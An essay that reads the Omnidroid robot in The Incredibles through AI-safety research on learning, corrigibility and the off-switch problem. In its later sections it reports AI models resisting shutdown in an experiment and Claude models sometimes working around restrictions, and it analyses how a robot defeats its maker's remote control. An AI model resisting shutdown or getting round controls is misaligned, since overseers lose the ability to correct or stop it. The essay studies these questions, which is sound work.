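# The Omnidroid in The Incredibles: a learning robot that turns on its maker

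## The film and what its robot does

The Omnidroid is a series of battle robots in *The Incredibles*, a 2004 computer-animated film that Brad Bird wrote and directed for Pixar Animation Studios. The film's villain, Syndrome, invented the robots. He has no superpowers and has grown rich by making weapons. He lures superheroes into fights with his robots, uses the results to build better ones, and finally sends the best of them to attack the city of Metroville. He plans to defeat it in front of a crowd by secretly using a remote control, but the robot shoots the remote off his arm, and Syndrome ends up unconscious. The film is mostly a comedy about a family, and the robot has only a few scenes, but those scenes touch on questions that AI researchers debate: how a machine gets better at its task, whether its maker can still stop it, and who is responsible for the damage.

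The film is set in a version of the 1960s in which some people, called Supers, have powers. Mr. Incredible is enormously strong. On the day of his wedding to Elastigirl, who can stretch into any shape, a boy named Buddy Pine arrives in rocket boots he made himself and asks to be his sidekick. Mr. Incredible tells him that he works alone. The same day, Mr. Incredible stops a man from killing himself and halts a train just short of a broken track, and both the man and the injured passengers sue him. More lawsuits against Supers follow, until the government bans Supers from using their powers in public and gives them new identities. Fifteen years later, Mr. Incredible is Bob Parr, an overweight insurance claims adjuster with a wife and three children, and he badly wants his old life back. Buddy has renamed himself Syndrome.

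### How the film and its villain came about

Bird first sketched the family in 1993. In the Museum of the Moving Image's *A Pinewood Dialogue with Brad Bird* (2020), the transcript of a public interview, he traces the idea to his worry that he could not both make a film and be a really good father. His first feature, *The Iron Giant* (1999), failed at the box office, and in 2000 he took the superhero story to his old classmate John Lasseter at Pixar. According to a *Variety* review cited in TCM's *The Incredibles*, Bird was the first outside filmmaker Pixar hired for a feature. The film was the studio's first feature with human characters throughout, and Pixar's engineers had to develop new ways of rendering muscle and skin.

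Syndrome was not in the film that Bird proposed, in which the villain was named Xerek. Syndrome had a small part in an early version of the opening, where he attacked the couple at home and died in an explosion. The filmmakers dropped that opening but liked him better than Xerek, so they made him the main villain. In CinemaBlend's *Brad Bird Shares Some Cool Alternate Story Ideas For Incredibles 2*, Bird calls both Syndrome and his boyhood self, Buddy, "a late arrival". The rejected fan's grudge behind the robot's actions in the finished film was therefore added only after Pixar had taken on the project.

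The film opened in the United States on November 5, 2004 and earned about $632 million worldwide. It won Academy Awards for best animated feature and sound editing, and was nominated for sound mixing and original screenplay. Writing nominations were rare for animated features, which had received two since 2001 and no wins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passing a crucial test of characters*. The film also won the Hugo Award for best dramatic presentation, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Incredibles, The*. The Writers Guild of America later included the screenplay in its *101 Greatest Screenplays of the 21st Century*.

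The film's most recent honour is its selection for the National Film Registry, the Library of Congress's list of American films to preserve. *Announcing the 2025 National Film Registry* (Library of Congress, 2026) includes it among 25 new titles. The library announced these 2025 selections on January 29, 2026, according to a directors' guild notice congratulating its members, several of whom were among the filmmakers (DGA, 2026).

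### The first escape is a cover story

The film introduces the robot through a job offer. Bob has just lost his job at the insurance company after throwing his boss through several walls. He then finds a device with a recorded message from a woman named Mirage. She tells him that something has gone wrong at a remote testing site and that equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars is at risk. She offers him three times his annual salary. He accepts and tells his wife he is going to a conference.

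On the jet, Mirage tells Mr. Incredible that the Omnidroid is a secret prototype whose artificial intelligence lets it solve any problem it meets. He interrupts to guess that it got "smart enough to wonder why" it should take orders, and she replies, "We lost control," according to the transcription at TV Tropes' *Quotes / A.I. Is a Crapshoot*. *The Incredibles* (Weschler, 2005), a set of notes on the dialogue for learners of English, covers the rest of the briefing. The robot is loose in the jungle on the island of Nomanisan, and the staff have left for their own safety. Mr. Incredible is to shut it down without completely destroying it, since it represents "a significant investment". He should do so quickly, because it is a learning robot and every moment he spends fighting it teaches it more about how to beat him.

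Much of this is accurate. The robot is an expensive prototype that learns, but the claim that it is out of control is a lie. Syndrome put it on the island to fight a Super and invented the emergency to bring one there. The film reveals this gradually. After the fight, an order goes out to sound the "all clear" and invite the winner to dinner, which suggests that the emergency was staged. The host doesn't come to the dinner, and Mirage explains that he likes his anonymity. Syndrome doesn't admit until the second visit that he "went through quite a few supers" to make the robot a worthy opponent.

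Fans have noticed the trick but tend to understate Mirage's part in it. TV Tropes lists the scene under "Accidental Truth" because she never corrects Mr. Incredible's guess, which later comes close to being right. But she also confirms the guess when she says "We lost control." Other retellings repeat only what Mr. Incredible is told. In Shmoop's *The Incredibles Scenes 11-15 Summary*, the robot's AI "went crazy" and it devastated a secret government site. Readers who rely on that version will count two rebellious robots in the film, when there is only one. The film leaves open whether Syndrome could have stopped this earlier robot mid-fight, but it is doing what he built it to do, where he wanted it done.

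The models have no settled names. Mirage calls the first one the Omnidroid 9000, while fan sites call it v.8, v.X8 or 08. Pixar's website calls the last and largest robot the Omnidroid 1000. It is simplest to identify them by where they fight, as the first island robot, the stronger island robot, and the final Omnidroid in Metroville.

The first island robot is a sphere on five jointed legs, each ending in a four-fingered claw that can spin like a saw. It can also fold itself up and roll. The lasers listed in the Incredibles Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, come from the video game. Mr. Incredible, who is out of shape, drops onto the island by air and struggles to keep up with the robot. The fight moves to the crater of a volcano, where he pulls off one of the robot's two clusters of sensors, throws it into the lava and climbs inside the body through the gap. The robot has no good way of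 getting him out, and when it punches at him, its claws go through its own armour. He keeps moving until it reaches in and tears out its own power source.

Mr. Incredible goes home delighted with his win. He trains, buys a sports car and pays his family more attention. Accounts differ about how often he fights. TCM's synopsis has him battling the robot repeatedly over three months. Pixar Wiki's *The Incredibles* describes one fight, with the next summons two months later. The dialogue fits a single fight better, because when Syndrome appears he talks about "the last one", which Mr. Incredible trashed, and the major modifications he had to make afterwards.

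### The stronger robot and the files

Mirage calls with a new assignment, and on the island an automated voice tells Mr. Incredible to come to the conference room at two for a briefing. He finds another Omnidroid there. According to the Disney Wiki, it throws him out of the room and into the jungle, overpowers him easily and seems to anticipate his moves. It has him in its claws and is about to cut off his head when Syndrome steps in, announcing like a ringside commentator that this robot is bigger and badder than the last one.

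The remote first appears here. Syndrome wears it on his arm and uses it to stop the robot before it kills Mr. Incredible and to make it drop him. He reveals that he is Buddy, still Mr. Incredible's "biggest fan", and says that being turned away by him taught him that he could count on nobody. He has since found that whole countries will pay heavily for respect, and he sells them weapons. He boasts that he has now made one that "only I can defeat", and is about to say what he will do with it when he realises that Mr. Incredible has got him "monologing". Mr. Incredible uses the distraction to attack, fails, and flees.

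Mr. Incredible hides in a cave, behind the skeleton of another Super, Gazerbeam. Early in the film, a newspaper reports Gazerbeam missing, using his civilian name, and Mr. Incredible's friend Frozone attributes the disappearance to trouble adjusting to ordinary life. Before he died, Gazerbeam carved the word KRONOS into the rock. Syndrome's probe finds the bones, misidentifies them as Mr. Incredible's and reports him dead.

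The word turns out to be the password to Syndrome's computer. Mr. Incredible breaks into the base, types it in and finds records of the Supers who came to the island before him, dozens of them according to TCM, each marked as dead. Weschler's notes define Syndrome's phrase "went through" as trying to build something, but the files show that he meant getting these Supers killed. The Incredibles Wiki has used the same material to assemble a history in which six earlier models killed at least fifteen named Supers. In a typical case, Gazerbeam destroyed the fourth robot and the fifth killed him.

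The robot is absent from the next stretch of the film. Syndrome's guards capture Mr. Incredible because a homing device in his new suit gives him away. Elastigirl flies in to look for him, and Syndrome shoots down her plane, knowing that there are children on board. She survives, as do her children Dash, who runs at superhuman speed, and Violet, who can turn invisible and create force fields. By then Mirage has had enough of Syndrome, who had dared Mr. Incredible to kill her, betting that he wouldn't. She tells Syndrome to bet his own life next time, and she sets Mr. Incredible free.

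### The final Omnidroid in Metroville

By the time the family reunites in the jungle, a rocket carrying the final Omnidroid is on its way to the city. Syndrome captures all four of them and finishes the speech he broke off earlier. He plans for the robot to do some damage and panic the crowds, so that he can arrive when all hope seems gone and save everyone. He will be a hero for as long as it amuses him, and when he is old he will sell his inventions so that anybody can be a hero.

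The final Omnidroid is much larger than the others and has a laser and claws that it can launch with rockets. In the Incredibles Wiki's account of the attack, the robot climbs out of the rocket and wrecks the streets, and the army's weapons have no effect on it. It hurls a fuel truck that would have crushed several bystanders, but Syndrome swoops in and catches the truck. His plan is working so far, although the bystanders were in real danger. He then flies up to the robot and throws a punch while pressing a button on the remote. One of the robot's limbs comes off as if he had knocked it loose, which impresses the crowd.

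Then the robot shoots the remote off Syndrome's arm, apparently having worked out that the remote was controlling it. As Syndrome tries to get away, a second shot hits one of his rocket boots, and he spins into a building and knocks himself out.

Syndrome has lost the remote, the only means of control that the film shows him using. According to The Incredibles Wiki, the remote can stop an Omnidroid, detach one or more of its limbs and fire its claws. In the last fight it also controls the rockets that let the robot fly. Syndrome appears to have no spare, no spoken command and no colleague in the city with a second switch. The final Omnidroid is now out of control, as Mirage had falsely claimed its predecessor was.

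The shot knocks the remote to the street, but it still works. Using Violet's powers and some help from Mirage, the family has escaped and reached the city. They do badly against the robot at first. It brings its whole weight down on Violet's force field, stunning her, and throws Mr. Incredible into a building. Frozone, who can make ice, freezes the robot's joints, but this has no effect.

Mr. Incredible lands near the remote, recognizes it from the island and shouts that he has it, which draws the robot to him. He presses a button and another of the robot's limbs drops off. Everyone then handles the remote without knowing which button does what. Dash runs off with it, crosses the lake on Frozone's back, and drops it. Violet, invisible, picks it up and presses something that sends the robot flying over their heads into another building. Another press starts the rocket in a severed claw that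 Mr. Incredible is holding.

That gives Mr. Incredible the idea of using the robot's own claw against it. On the island, a robot had pierced its own armour trying to reach him, and he realises that "the only thing hard enough to penetrate it is itself". He points the claw at the robot and holds on. Elastigirl, who now has the remote, waits for the robot to come closer so that it is easier to hit, while Frozone slows it with a wall of ice. When she presses the button, the claw shoots through the robot's body and out the other side, taking the core with it. The robot stands still for a few seconds, then tips over into the lake and explodes.

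Syndrome wakes up in time to see the crowd cheering for the family. The government has frozen his assets but has not caught him. He gets to the Parrs' house before the family does and seizes their baby, Jack-Jack, to raise as his sidekick. Jack-Jack turns out to have powers too, and frightens Syndrome into dropping him. Mr. Incredible throws his car at the waiting aircraft, and one of its engines sucks Syndrome in by the cape.

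## How the Omnidroid learns

The Omnidroid learns both during a fight and between versions. Mirage warns Mr. Incredible that it is a learning robot, meaning that it changes its own behaviour while it fights. Syndrome mentions the major modifications he made after the last robot lost, which is learning between versions, where a person studies a finished fight and builds another machine.

Summaries tend to credit the Omnidroid's progress to its own learning and leave out Syndrome's work. According to TCM's synopsis, Mr. Incredible's fights help to develop the mind of a machine "which learns from its mistakes". The Incredibles Wiki attributes the final Omnidroid's intelligence to the robots learning from the Supers they fight. But the first island robot tore out its own power source, so whatever it had learned in its last minutes could reach the next robot only if Syndrome recovered it. The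 film never shows him doing so. Mirage's request that Mr. Incredible leave the robot mostly intact would make sense if Syndrome wanted its recordings, but the only reason she gives is the money.

### The record of Supers and models

The best evidence for learning between versions is in the files that Mr. Incredible opens with the password KRONOS. The files match dead Supers to numbered robots, starting with the X1. Fans have filled out this record from the DVD extras and count the first island robot as the eighth model, the stronger one as the ninth and the final Omnidroid as the tenth.

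According to the Incredibles Wiki's *The 3rd and final stage of Operation Kronos*, each Omnidroid model kills Supers until one of them beats it. Syndrome then uses the fight data he has collected to build a better model, sends it to kill the Super who won, and keeps using it until someone beats it too.

Macroburst, who could project high winds, is the earliest example. The X1, which ran on treads, had killed three Supers before Macroburst destroyed it. Syndrome replaced the treads with legs in the X2, which killed Macroburst. Hypershock, who could cause small earthquakes with his fists, destroyed the X3 and then died fighting the X4. Mr. Incredible's two fights, the only ones the audience sees, follow the same pattern. He beats the eighth model and loses to the ninth.

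The full sequence, as The Incredibles Wiki reconstructs it, looks like this:

| Model | Supers it killed | Who beat it | Main change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Universal Man, Psycwave, Everseer | Macroburst | First model |
| X2 | Macroburst, Phylange, Blazestone | Unknown | Two legs instead of treads |
| X3 | Downburst and at least one other | Hypershock | Three legs |
| X4 | Hypershock, Apogee, Blitzerman, Tradewind, Vectress and two others | Gazerbeam | Four legs, sensors facing four ways |
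| 5 | Gazerbeam, Stormicide | Gamma Jack | Flatter, longer body |
| 6 | Gamma Jack | Unknown, if anyone | Spherical body |
| 7 | Unknown | Unknown, if anyone | Five legs, second sensor cluster |
| 8 (first island robot) | None known | Mr. Incredible | Little visible change |
| 9 (stronger island robot) | None known | Nobody | Larger, new version of the AI |
| 10 (final Omnidroid) | None shown | The family and Frozone | Much larger, with a sixth leg, lasers and rocket-powered claws |

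Syndrome redesigned the robot in response to its defeats, which doesn't fit the popular idea that it improves with each Super it defeats. The X4 killed seven people, and Syndrome replaced it only after Gazerbeam beat it. At least ten of the fifteen named victims had never beaten a robot, as far as anyone has worked out, and none of their deaths led to a new model. The robot's victories may still have helped, since Syndrome recorded those fights too.

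Three models are exceptions. No known defeat led to the seventh or eighth, and Syndrome based the tenth on the ninth, which had won. By then he had a robot that could beat Mr. Incredible, so he had less reason to wait for another loss.

Fans deduced the model numbers of the robots that killed Gazerbeam and Gamma Jack, and other fan lists give only a range. The pictures in the files are also unreliable, because the same one is used for the X1 and the X3. The order of events is fairly certain for the early models, but the reasons for each change are mostly guesswork. For example, according to the wiki, the sixth model had electronics hardened against Gamma Jack's radiation powers, but nothing in the film's dialogue confirms this.

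Syndrome missed a flaw when he redesigned the Omnidroid. The eighth model wrecked itself because its claws could pierce its own armour. The final Omnidroid has the same weakness, and Syndrome made it worse by putting rockets in the claws. The ninth model's win may have hidden the problem, since that robot caught Mr. Incredible before he could get inside it.

### What the robot learns while it is fighting

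The film shows much less learning than Mirage's warning suggests. In the first fight, Mr. Incredible does most of the adapting. Flooby Nooby's *the cinematography of incredibles part 3* (2014), a shot-by-shot study, describes him discovering that punches do nothing and that pulling at vulnerable parts works better. The robot keeps punching holes in itself. It eventually changes tactics and reaches inside itself, but this destroys it.

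The stronger island robot seems to anticipate Mr. Incredible's moves in the conference room, but this is at least as good evidence for learning between versions as for learning during the fight. Syndrome built the robot after studying Mr. Incredible's previous fight and, according to The Incredibles Wiki, gave it a new version of the AI, so it could have known how he fights from the start.

The clearest case of learning comes in Metroville, where the final Omnidroid loses a limb and works out that Syndrome's remote is responsible, too quickly for anyone to have reprogrammed it. Later it goes after whoever is holding the remote. Even this might be reasoning with abilities it already had rather than learning a new skill, and the film doesn't give enough detail to tell. The only explanation is Mirage's remark that the robot's artificial intelligence lets it solve any problem.

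### How real systems compare

Most modern AI systems also improve in two separate ways. The first is training, which changes the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Training usually changes them in many small steps so that the model does better on some measure. Developers usually leave the weights alone after they release the model, but it can still adapt in a second way during use, because its response depends on everything it has received so far. If a user corrects a chatbot, it can avoid the mistake for the rest of the conversation, but it may repeat the mistake in the next one unless the software has saved a note.

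Both kinds of learning are older than the film. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that practised by playing against a copy of itself, a method researchers call self-play. After each move, one side adjusted how it scored positions, while the other kept the same scoring method for the whole game. If the first side won, the second adopted its method. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reported that AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beaten an earlier champion program 100 games to none.

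The Omnidroid's development is closer to training against opponents chosen to expose weaknesses than to self-play, since it never fights another Omnidroid in the film. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of training for AlphaStar, a program that plays a war strategy game. The researchers trained "exploiters" to find flaws in the main players so that further training could remove them. They also kept old versions as opponents, because a program that learns to beat its latest rival can forget how to beat earlier ones. Once a new Omnidroid has killed the Super who beat the last one, Syndrome can't test whether later versions could still beat that Super.

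Fixing one flaw at a time has also proved hard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in a superhuman Go program, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that these programs won more than 97% of games against it. Some later defences stopped the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) that newly trained attackers could beat all the defences they tested. The final Omnidroid is an easier case, since the flaw that destroys it had already shown up.

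Syndrome has perhaps a few dozen fights to learn from, far fewer than the millions of games AlphaGo Zero had. Much of what looks like the robot's progress is ordinary engineering, because he also redesigns its body by hand for each model, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training changed only its weights. The technical data that Mirage shows Mr. Incredible lists revision 4.0 of the AI in the eighth model, so Syndrome may have changed the hardware about twice as often as the software.

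The Omnidroid's ability to learn during a fight has a close real counterpart in walking robots. In *LocoFormer* (2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal trained a single controller on a huge variety of simulated robots and gave it a long memory of its recent movements. It could control machines it had never encountered and cope when a motor failed. In extreme cases it fell over in its first attempts and did better in later ones, with no further training. A robot that adjusts to an opponent mid-fight is therefore not far-fetched, but LocoFormer was adjusting to the body it was controlling, a much narrower problem than the ones the Omnidroid solves.

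Systems that keep changing their weights after release are less common. *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), by Google researchers Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, described language models as limited to what they learned in training and what is in their current input. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by having a model write its own study notes on new passages and then train on them. With the passages no longer in its input, the model answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

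Some companies have instead made the gap between versions very short. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor released a new version of their code-suggestion model, collected data on which suggestions programmers accepted, and trained the next version on that data. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. This is still learning between versions, as in Syndrome's cycle, but an automatic process makes the improvements that Syndrome made himself.

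### What the test fights reward

Nobody in the film mentions a score or a reward, so the robot's goal has to be inferred from how Syndrome tests it. He keeps a model that beats its opponent and replaces one that loses. The film doesn't show him penalising a robot for endangering him, and he stays out of sight during the first island fight. Nor does it show him testing whether a robot will still obey the remote when it could stop him from using it.

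*Save The Day*, Pixar's page about the film, describes the final robot as "custom designed by Syndrome to defeat Mr. Incredible". That fits the island tests, but in Metroville the robot has to frighten a crowd and then lose on cue to Syndrome, who has no powers. He has spent years selecting for robots that win, and he starts the performance by flying at this one and punching it, which makes him look like another opponent.

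On the other side, the stronger island robot does stop when Syndrome uses the remote, so the device worked at least once before Metroville, and he may have tested it many times off screen. He may also have programmed the robot not to hurt him. But in the island scene the remote seems to act directly on the claws. The scene shows that Syndrome could override that robot, but not whether anything in its design or training made it willing to be overridden.

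A real experiment shows how a test can miss this kind of difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The program learned to reach the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, because heading for the end had earned just as much during training. On the island, the goals "beat the Super" and "beat anyone who attacks" would likewise produce the same fights, and would lead to different behavior only when the attacker is Syndrome.

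The tests in the reconstructed record also leave out team fights, pitting the robot against one Super at a time, while in Metroville it faces five. Syndrome had originally picked one of the five, Frozone, to fight the eighth model, but he and Mirage switched targets after she saw Frozone with Mr. Incredible. In the city, Frozone freezes the ground under the final Omnidroid, Elastigirl trips it, and it falls over.

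## Why the robot attacks the remote control

On the jet to the island, long before the final Omnidroid rebels, Mr. Incredible guesses that the prototype "got smart enough to wonder why it had to take orders". He is wrong about that robot, but some fans have applied his guess to the final one. The Incredibles Wiki describes the final Omnidroid as so intelligent that it begins to question why its creator has to control it. Pixar's character note is vaguer: "Omnidroid has a mind of its own."

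The robot could also have shot the remote because it was a danger to the robot, as another entry in The Incredibles Wiki says. Or it may have mistaken Syndrome, with his costume and staged attack, for another opponent. TV Tropes leans towards this view, and adds that Syndrome hadn't programmed the robot not to harm its creator. Only Mr. Incredible's guess requires the robot to want anything like freedom.

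### Testing the explanations against the scene

The film briefly shows the fight from the robot's point of view, with text over the picture. In TV Tropes' transcription, the text includes "control stolen by external signal", identifies the remote as the source and ends with "DESTROY REMOTE". The word "stolen" would be a natural label for any outside interference, though it might also suggest resentment. The transcribed text doesn't mention orders or Syndrome. TV Tropes takes the text as evidence that the robot is following its programming.

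Resentment of orders also poorly explains why the robot attacks the remote. In the city, Syndrome uses the remote to make one of the robot's limbs fall off, not to give an order it could question or refuse. The robot's actual instructions were to attack Metroville, and it keeps attacking after Syndrome is unconscious, when a machine that objected to those instructions would have had a good opportunity to stop.

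Self-protection explains more of the robot's behavior, since it shoots at the remote before it shoots at Syndrome and later pursues whoever has the device. BreezeWiki's *Omnidroid 10*, a fan-written account of the fight, describes it firing at Dash as he runs for the remote and tangling its own limbs as it snatches at the device in invisible Violet's hands. But the robot also shoots Syndrome's rocket boot after he has lost the remote and is trying to escape, which makes more sense if it regards him as an opponent. It also tries to crush Dash and Violet before anyone in the family has found the remote, though a robot sent to wreck a city might do that to anyone.

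The best explanation probably combines the two. A robot built to win fights has to deal with whatever its opponent is using against it, and Syndrome is using the remote. Resentment is possible, but nothing in the scene requires it.

### The off-switch argument

AI researchers have a general argument for why a machine with no feelings about freedom might still resist shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection, by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess while it is off, so letting someone turn it off would be very bad by its own standards.

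The argument has four premises:

1. The system has an objective and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. It will achieve more of that objective if it keeps running than if someone shuts it down.
3. It can foresee the shutdown and has some way of preventing it.
4. Nothing in its objective counts against preventing it.

If all four are true, the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point in Scientific American with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

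The third premise explains why ordinary chess programs don't resist being shut down. They choose only among moves on the board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) noted in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program shut down at the press of a button. But they argued that once a system is capable enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it, almost any objective gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

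"Corrigibility" calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive its makers. If its shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair the button or at least tell someone. Any new systems it builds must be corrigible too. A corrigible Omnidroid that accidentally knocked the remote off Syndrome's arm would pick it up and give it back.

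The obvious way to make a robot accept being shut down is to reward it for shutting down, and Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward matters. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying on with its task and 4 for shutting down after someone presses the button, which is 50% likely. It can expect 7 points. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10% by giving up one point of performance on its task, it can expect 8.5, so it will interfere with the button. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the robot can expect 15 points by behaving normally and 18.9 by giving up a point to make a press 90% likely, so it will try to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warned that such a robot might harm people on purpose so that they shut it down.

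In this simple case, making both outcomes worth 10 points removes both incentives. But the robot then has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

### How much the argument predicts

The main objection is to the fourth premise. A system may have several goals, and as Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), staying on could help it with one goal while conflicting with another, such as respecting people's preferences. Nobody can tell whether it will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has.

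Thorstad adds that a request to shut down suggests that something bad may happen if the system carries on, and a system that cares about the result should take that into account. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. Defenders of the off-switch argument can reply that a system might not care what people want. Thorstad answers that they need to show this, because it doesn't follow from the usefulness of staying on.

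He also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. The results support the worry that having a task can be enough to make a model resist shutdown, but they also support Thorstad, because clear instructions removed nearly all of the resistance.

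Other philosophers have reached similarly mixed conclusions about the broader idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much unless one knows the goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the off-switch argument but concedes that it establishes "an incentive, not a prediction".

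Syndrome's tests suggest that the final Omnidroid's objective is to win fights. If so, it fits the argument unusually well. Syndrome is using the remote to make the robot lose this fight, so the robot will do better without it. The robot doesn't have to foresee the danger, because it has already lost a limb to the remote. It can trace the signal and hit the remote from a distance with its laser. The stronger island robot stopped on command, but it had no laser, so its obedience is weak evidence of what it would have done with one.

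Thorstad's point about requests doesn't help Syndrome, because Syndrome never makes a request. The dog hears its owner telling it to drop something, while the Omnidroid loses a leg after a stranger in a cape punches it, which is hard to distinguish from an enemy attack. Syndrome could perhaps have built a robot that knew the fight was staged and lost on purpose, but the film doesn't show him considering it.

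Syndrome instead built something close to what Soares and colleagues warned against. They thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable system may find a way around limits that look solid to the people who set them. They compared this approach, which Syndrome took with his remote, to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

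A more recent approach tries to remove the incentive through training. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple programs to collect coins in small grid worlds without preferring longer games to shorter ones. The programs scored close to the maximum both for this neutrality and for collecting coins in whatever time they had. Thorstad sees a drawback in that they pass up longer games even when these would be much more useful. An Omnidroid trained this way would have no reason to prolong its operation, but it might still shoot the remote to keep its limbs, since losing them makes it a worse fighter for as long as it runs.

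### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead making the robot uncertain about its objective. The robot in the paper tries to do what is good for a particular person, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

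Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it would help. Waiting is therefore worth +6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

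A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval. If the person has perfect judgement, the robot gets +10 either way. If the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth only +9 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
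|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | +6 | +4.6 |
| Certain of +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | +9 |

In this example, waiting remains the uncertain robot's best choice until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think a robot should always defer. For example, they thought it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child an off switch. A robot that is too unsure of what people want also isn't much use to them.

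Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a related doubt by imagining a system whose makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without telling it what satisfies them. The system would try to learn which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

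The Omnidroid is further from this solution than the robot that is certain of +10, because that robot is at least trying to benefit the person with the switch. Nothing in the film suggests that the Omnidroid is trying to benefit Syndrome. If it were, it would infer from the button press that he wanted it to lose, and he would get his staged victory. But the people of Metroville would still have to rely on Syndrome's judgement about when to end the attack.

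### The remote as a safeguard

The remote would be a poor safeguard even against a less clever robot. Syndrome wears it in plain view on his arm while he fights the machine it controls, partly because to stage the fight he has to press the buttons himself and make the result look like his own strength. This puts the remote within range of the robot's laser, on the person the robot has most reason to shoot.

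The remote also does nothing unless someone presses a button. Many lawnmowers, by contrast, stop when the user lets go of the handle. If the Omnidroid had needed a constant signal to keep running, shooting the remote could have shut it down. The robot would then have had a reason, under the off-switch argument, to protect the remote, but also to stop Syndrome from turning the signal off.

The remote has no password, so anyone can use it, and the family work it by trial and error. The lack of a password would have been a serious problem if a thief or rival had taken the remote on the island, but it is lucky in Metroville, where a remote that responded only to Syndrome would have been useless while he was unconscious.

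The remote still works after the attack, and the robot doesn't disable its own receiver, which would have ended the threat for good. The film never shows the receiver, but the robot must have one, because its limbs and rockets still respond to the buttons. Perhaps Syndrome put it where the robot's AI couldn't interfere with it. If so, this was his one effective precaution, and it allows the family to win.

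Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires its AI models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. By that standard, the final Omnidroid should have left the remote alone and lost the fight. The draft addresses the model's own behaviour, as Soares and colleagues recommended, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it came out. A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

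## Who is to blame, and how the film has been read

By the time the final Omnidroid shoots at the remote, Syndrome has used earlier models to kill at least fifteen Supers, by fans' count, and has sent this one to attack a city. The robots did what he wanted in all those killings. Those killings are misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as intended. Loss of control is a different danger, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people in charge and they can't stop it. *The Incredibles* contains both, but misuse comes first and accounts for every death the film attributes to the robots.

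### What Syndrome has to answer for

If the remote had worked and the robot had lost as planned, the Supers on the island would still be dead and the streets of Metroville would still be in ruins. The bystanders in the path of the fuel truck would still have depended on Syndrome catching it. He would also have become a celebrated hero, and the public would have had little reason to look into his past. The robot's disobedience puts the city in more danger because nobody can end the attack, but it also ruins the fraud.

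Syndrome didn't intend that extra danger, and the robot attacks him too, but someone who releases a weapon into a crowd is responsible for what it does there, even when it doesn't follow the plan. He also had reason to expect trouble, because the cover story that brought Mr. Incredible to the island was about a learning robot that had escaped its makers' control. Syndrome's operation had thought of this failure and found it believable enough to fool an experienced hero. He still went into the city with one remote and, apparently, no backup.

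Mirage shares some of the blame, since she recruited Mr. Incredible and told him the lie. She later helped the family, which counts in her favour, but only after Syndrome had gambled with her life.

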